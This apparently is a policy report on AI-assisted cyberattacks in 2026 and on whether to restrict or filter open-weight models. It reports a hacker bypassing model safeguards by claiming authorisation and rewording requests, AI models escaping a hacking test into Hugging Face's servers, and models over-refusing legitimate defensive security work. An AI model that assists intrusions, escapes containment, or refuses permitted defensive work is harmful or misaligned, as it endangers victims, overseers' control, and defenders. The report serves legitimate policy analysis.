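PHP2Shell caused the most alarm, because a large share of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), teams at the California company Calif and at Wiz, part of Google, used the hosted models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build working exploits. Both teams were defenders using the models as their developers intended, and Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme for repairing open-source software.

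An audit for the PHP Foundation had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the developers had more urgent problems, couldn't agree on a fix, and knew of no way to exploit it. A model later found one. Until then, people had been protected because the ability to exploit such flaws was scarce, which shows why the difference between finding and exploiting flaws matters outside benchmarks.

The harm then came through a leak. The PHP developers had planned to release the fix on October 22. Someone mentioned the flaws on a public forum, apparently unaware that they were secret, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for releasing a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the fix came out. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) also attributes the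 emergency schedule to a leak. Silcock, a software developer who says he is no security expert, finds the order of events confusing. Some commentators think the danger was exaggerated because the exploits relied on unrealistic assumptions.

The GitLab flaw had been present for 12 years in versions that organisations run on their own servers, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). GitLab stores and manages source code, so breaking into it can give an attacker access to other software. An attacker soon tried to exploit the flaw at Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project. Alpine had already upgraded GitLab, but when it rebuilt the server, it found that the existing copy of the programming language Ruby still contained the flaw. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*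 (2026) describes an attempt rather than a successful theft.

Disclosures had been climbing for months before GLM-5.3's weights were published, so the fact that this wave came eight weeks after publication doesn't show that the release caused it. In May, Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reported that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had received four times as many vulnerability reports in January to March 2026 as in the previous 90 days, from more than twice as many people. In July, Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly update, excluding another 427 in the code its browser shares with Chrome. Attackers had already exploited two of the 622, or about 0.3%.

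Restricted access probably produced part of the increase in disclosures. The security company VulnCheck notes that Microsoft takes part in Project Glasswing and has its own AI tool for finding flaws. Each disclosure is a sign that someone found a flaw and told the software's maker, as the head start was meant to allow. But users then have to install the update before attackers study it and exploit the flaw. A rise in disclosures can therefore mean that defenders are succeeding, that attackers are about to succeed, or both.

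### Which models attackers are known to have used

The best-documented case involves hosted models. OALABS, a security research group, obtained the working files of a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. According to Uren, the hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the rest by researching the target, writing exploit code and collecting the data. He also carelessly edited his own CV on a machine he was using for the attacks.

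The safeguards barely slowed him down. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He told the models that the companies had authorised the work, and when a request failed he reworded it less aggressively. Uren concludes that legitimate testing and criminal hacking look alike unless the user's intent is known. The case is strong evidence that the models made an unskilled attacker more capable, though OALABS had no record of what he could have done without one. Uren also thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible, but the hacker is not known to have used that model.

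Britain's NCSC has still made the most direct statement about open-weight models, linking the autumn's rise in attacks to cheap open models as well as to resold hosted access. The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 contributing to the rise, since its weights came out at the end of August. But the agency doesn't break the attacks down by model, so older and weaker open models could also explain the rise.

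In the ConnectWise break-in, the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open framework in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses, against the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The group made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. This case is harder to classify because an open framework is software for directing a model, and the model might be hosted rather than open-weight.

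Investigators are also much more likely to notice when an attacker uses a hosted model. Its developer keeps records and can publish a report when it finds abuse, whereas the records of a model run on a criminal's own machine stay on that machine. OALABS learned about its hacker only because it received his files. Suppose investigators could identify the model in 30% of attacks that used a hosted one and 3% of attacks that used an open one. If attackers used the two equally often, hosted models would appear in ten times as many reports. So the shortage of recorded cases involving GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that attackers weren't using them.

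Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task is the bottleneck in the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by letting a few people direct teams of agents through every stage of an intrusion. Saxe bases this on Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude, a hosted model. Extending those reports to privately run open weights is a reasonable forecast, but recorded cases had not yet confirmed it by October.

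### The April predictions and Lambert's second thoughts

In April, several people predicted what would happen if attackers gained an ability like Mythos Preview's. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said that if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Mowshowitz expected attackers to learn of previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, and chaos to follow. Chmura (2026) was more measured, predicting in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, with a greater risk of large disruptions.

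Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed early in the autumn. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that people feared, yet little had visibly changed in the month or more since its weights were published. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but thought existing trouble would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. He had always taken this risk more seriously than some past fears about open models, and in an earlier Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called the danger to digital infrastructure far more tangible.

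Black October followed, and on October 30 Lambert (2026) collected the April predictions quoted above and reconsidered them in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He admitted he should have defined "fine", and doubted it was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a new period of instability in measured terms. He now distinguishes between technology companies having to work very hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down.

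By that standard, the worst predictions had not come true by the end of October. Lambert thinks the chaos Mowshowitz predicted had so far mainly affected people who run large digital services. The Firefox study also supports his point that a working exploit is one stage of a longer process. Chmura's forecast has held up best, since attackers exploited PHP and tried to exploit GitLab soon after the flaws became known. However, the evidence doesn't show that either attack used an open-weight model.

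Lambert's argument doesn't account for the head start that defenders had. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months after Mythos Preview, and in that time defenders had used the restricted model to find thousands of flaws. If attackers had received the same ability on April 7, all of those flaws would have been open to attack. The quiet September is therefore much weaker evidence about releasing such a model without a head start, which Wiblin warned of and Lambert said would have been fine, than about releasing one after it.

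Damage may also take longer than two months to appear. Attackers need to set up the model, build tools around it and find targets, and victims often learn of a theft long afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that this kind of harm would grow visibly, with companies hacked and billions of dollars lost, so it is reasonable to wait for evidence before acting. A hostile superintelligence might hide until it was ready, but criminals have no reason to coordinate in that way. Waiting is riskier, however, than it was with the hosted models in June. If the evidence turns out badly, a government can stop the next release, but existing copies of GLM-5.3 will remain.

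## What the measures cost researchers and defenders

Both measures hinder legitimate work even when they succeed, because defenders learn from attack code and researchers learn from published weights. Filtering the training data could make a model worse at defensive tasks for all its users. Restricting the weights stops outsiders from running the model privately, retraining it or examining its internal activity, though it doesn't change the model's skills. Researchers have measured very little of either effect.

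### Defensive skills that filtering could weaken

Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, would probably lose the most from filtering, because they use the same techniques as intruders. Malware analysts take a malicious program apart to learn what it does, and a model that had never read malware source code would have less to compare a new sample with. Code reviewers would lose less, because ordinary code and old patches can teach a model to spot flaws such as a missing length check. But reviewers also have to decide which flaws to fix first, and a filtered model might be worse at judging which ones an attacker could exploit.

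*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, pairs offensive abilities with defensive ones. Detecting an intrusion is the counterpart of staying hidden during one, and it is hard to learn to detect intruders without learning how they hide.

These losses are plausible but unmeasured, because nobody is known to have trained otherwise identical models with and without attack code in their training data. The closest evidence comes from comparing how well existing models exploit and repair flaws. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave three AI systems the same 209 known memory-safety flaws and asked each to both exploit and repair them.

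| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5 but only three fewer repairs. So one model can be much worse than another at attacking but almost as good at repairing, which is what a developer who filters out attack code would want. But these models differ in many ways, and neither is known to have been trained without attack code.

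The same study also suggests that defenders need some attack skill to check their own work. The researchers had AI defenders change a program while AI attackers tried to break it. After a defender stopped the first exploit, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of those intervals included unfinished repairs, so the rate for finished repairs may be lower. A model that can't write exploits would need another model, or a person, to check its repairs this way.

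### What refusals already cost defenders

Research on models that refuse security work gives a rough idea of what happens when a model can't do it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 conversations from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

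The models refused most often on some of the most urgent tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing off ways into it) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none of those for help reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

The models were more likely to refuse students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The students might have mentioned it mainly when asking for riskier things, so the researchers retried the same tasks without those statements, and refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, since attackers often make false ones.

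These figures could overstate or understate the cost of filtering. A defender can reword a refused request, but rewording won't produce knowledge the model never learned. On the other hand, an analyst usually gives the model the malware or log to examine, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered biology models could still use information in the prompt. A filtered model might therefore help with a task that a more knowledgeable model refuses.

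A developer can reduce refusals without retraining on different data. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content instead of the user's stated intent. Their criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and how complex that attack is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A developer could use similar criteria to decide which training documents to filter out.

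The best-known case of a refusal during a real attack happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff didn't yet know who was responsible when they tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable.

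Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems. The company advises defenders to have a capable local model ready before an attack, but it doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its business depends on open models, so it has an interest in that advice, though the lockout itself is well documented.

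A vetted account might have solved the lockout, but the credentials would still have been sent outside the organization. Having the weights would have allowed the model to run locally and avoided this, which is a separate reason to want them.

### The case for training agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues argue in a February 2026 position paper that defenders need AI agents deliberately trained to attack. This goes further than asking developers not to remove defensive skills.

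A sophisticated exploit used to take an expert months, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent crude automated attacks to thousands. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make tailored attacks cheap enough to use on everyone. An attack is worth attempting when its chance of success is higher than its cost divided by what a success earns. If an attempt costs $50 and a success earns $10,000, more than one in 200 attempts must succeed, so an agent can be profitable without being an expert hacker.

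Data filtering probably won't prevent cyber misuse, because an AI agent can work out or look up much of what a filter removed from its training data. The filter also has to catch nearly everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

Defenders should therefore attack their own systems first to learn which flaws criminals could exploit in practice. The paper proposes tests that cover a whole attack, and training agents by reinforcement learning on simulated networks, where a program can check whether an exploit worked. These agents would stay in isolated, audited environments. Their successful attacks would be used to write patches and automatic tests, and to help train defensive agents that developers could release.

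The paper answers three objections:

- *Expert hacking may be too hard to teach.* Good records of real attacks are scarce, and agents handle specialist security tools badly. The paper accepts this as a serious research problem, and also accepts that keeping a successful agent in responsible hands would be harder still.
- *Criminals may not trust unreliable agents.* The reply is that early phishing kits were unreliable too, and that automating part of an attack is enough to change its cost. Events since February support this, including the hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies.
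- *AI progress may stall.* Zhuo and colleagues think it unwise to plan on that, and ten months later it has not happened.

The argument that these measures hurt defenders is weaker where it assumes that attack skill will turn into better defence. In five private test environments, Heldt and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.533 out of 1 for attacks and zero for repairs. On 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 succeeded at all 20 attacks but only 11 repairs. Developers still have to train repair skill and test it separately.

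Containment is also difficult. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test in a supposedly isolated environment and escaped through flaws nobody knew about. An agent trained to be better at attacking would presumably also be better at escaping.

The proposal is more compatible with filtering than its title suggests, because it would keep the attacking agent secured and release only defensive ones. A developer could in principle train a hacking agent for internal use and leave attack code out of the training data for the model it publishes.

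### Research that needs the weights

A hosted model returns answers, and for some kinds of work that isn't enough.

| Work | What it needs from the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how a model represents what it knows) | Access to the model's internal activity | Rathi and Radford found medical features inside Google's Gemma 2 9B and used them to label text for their filter |
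| Testing safeguards | The ability to retrain the model | Other researchers re-examined O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models |
| Reproduction | A fixed copy that nobody can alter or withdraw | Anthropic released an open-source replication of a model it had built for practising audits |
| Private or offline security work | A model that runs on the user's own machines | Hugging Face analysed its intrusion logs |

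The second example matters most for the debate about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues claimed a tenfold advantage, and a later paper could test that claim on the same models only because they had published the weights.

Private work includes much more than responding to emergencies. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists work with classified or legally privileged material, research that others must be able to repeat, and work that needs an audit trail for a court. It adds that hosted models regularly refuse authorised attack testing even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do such testing. This is a practitioner's experience rather than a measurement.

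No known survey counts how many research projects have failed or never started because researchers couldn't get model weights. Individual studies record smaller losses. For example, Heldt and colleagues had to exclude runs that a provider had blocked. They also got access to GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security work, so vetted access meets some researchers' needs.

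How much a restriction would hinder research depends on which models it covers. A rule limited to the most capable models would not affect research on Gemma 2 9B or O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are far too weak to carry out an intrusion. It would mainly limit outsiders who want to study the safeguards of the most capable models, which most need independent tests.

### Countries and defenders with fewer resources

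Restricting weights would also leave more of the world dependent on a few companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent), and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15%.

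Most countries can't train a leading model, but many can download a small one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Gomes argues that if governments take this option away, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor the risks. He doesn't expect falling prices to solve the problem, because although running a model has become much cheaper, the power to train one remains concentrated.

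His evidence for this displacement is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used banned AI tools. Neither shows what people would do if they lost access to open weights. The benefit he describes comes mainly from small models that run on ordinary servers, so restricting only the most capable models would harm poorer countries less than a general ban would.

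Europeans have similar worries. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes closed models as an American and Chinese duopoly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to keep copies of lawfully obtained weights in case a supplier cuts off access, and to maintain enough computing power to run them.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, which develops the open GLM models, lists competition and access for developing regions among the reasons for openness. But it says such benefits cannot by themselves determine whether a particular model's weights should be published.

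Withholding weights may also delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how soon different groups find a substitute for a restricted model. If a group finds one at an average rate of λ per year, its chance of still lacking one after t years is

e^(−λt),

which is also how much an immediate release would raise its chance of having the ability by then. Commey's baseline assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would have added 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. But for novice attackers, who have almost no way to get a substitute, it would add nearly 100.

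Commey's model assumes these rates, and each of the four release policies it compares, from controlled access to unrestricted publication, comes out best under some set of them. The model is useful because it separates states from novices. Arguments for openness often merge the two, but a novice won't necessarily get the ability just because a state will get it anyway.

### The dispute of July 2026

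The US government had already weighed many of these costs in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected public comments on open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* sets out three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction might make misuse harder, but it could also slow safety research and drive talent abroad. One commenter noted that researchers had used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

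NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting model weights at that time. It warned that the risks would persist if other countries didn't restrict weights too, and Chinese releases have since confirmed this. American policy mostly continued to favor open weights. The January 2025 export rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

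The debate reopened in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter opposing restrictions (Fortune, 2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it.

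Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent testers will find more flaws than one company. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The signatories want the government to widen access to computing and avoid "premature restrictions".

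Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the following Monday in a post published by Anthropic. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

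Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish open models. Interconnects, the newsletter whose author Nathan Lambert played down the danger of GLM-5.3, also signed. Google and OpenAI publish some open models too, but they earn most of their money from closed ones, so their signatures are more surprising. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they joined over the weekend after the letter came out.

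Anthropic sells only closed models, and all three of Amodei's measures could slow its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those accusing the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says that was never his aim. He also points to proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI companies alone should set the thresholds for exemption.

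The two sides disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, but his main example is biology, where someone might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. In software, a defender can sometimes write a repair in hours. Heldt and colleagues' results don't support a general rule in either direction. Models scored higher on repair in two of their private test environments and higher on attack in three, though the two tasks had different scoring rules.

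The letter's signatories and Amodei also disagree about timing. The signatories endorse evaluation but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. His position is stronger for weights than for most products, because published weights can't be recalled once harm is demonstrated. But neither document explains what should happen to an open model that fails. Mandatory testing would achieve little if the developer could publish the model anyway, but blocking publication would restrict open weights, which is what the signatories fear.

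### Possible compromises

One compromise is to publish a filtered model and host a fuller version for vetted users. Roland and colleagues' modular method would make this cheaper, because a single training run can produce both. Four removable modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

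The method has also been tested only against a mild attack. To see whether the removed knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues retrained their main models on about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million, roughly 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge.

Even if the separation held, this compromise would not have given Hugging Face the capable model it needed on its own machines unless the developer had given vetted defenders the full weights and accepted the risk of a leak. It would also do little to reduce marginal risk while people can download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would be more useful if the developers of the leading open models adopted it too.

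Delaying publication preserves most of the benefits of openness, provided that defenders use the time. In Commey's model, a head start works only if the selected defenders have protected themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the delay lasts for a time τ, the chance of success is

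μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose that defenders take five months on average to write and install repairs, and that attackers take five months on average to find a substitute, which is within the recent gap between hosted and open models. A six-month delay then succeeds 45% of the time. Doubling the delay to a year raises the success rate only to 50%, because attackers will often have found a substitute by then. With a six-month delay, cutting the defenders' average time to two months raises the success rate to 70%. Helping defenders write and install repairs may therefore do more than lengthening the delay.

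Supervised access would let researchers study a model's weights on machines controlled by the developer or a government institute, without taking a copy. They could examine the model's internal activity and try to retrain it, which would cover much of the work on interpretability and safeguards. AISI's full-access audits already work this way. Supervised access would not help a hospital that needs an offline model or a country that wants to adapt one to its own language.

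It would also let whoever controls the machines choose the researchers. A company might admit those who want to improve its safeguards and turn away those who want to show that the safeguards don't work. A public body could choose them instead, but it would still need developers' consent unless a law required them to take part.
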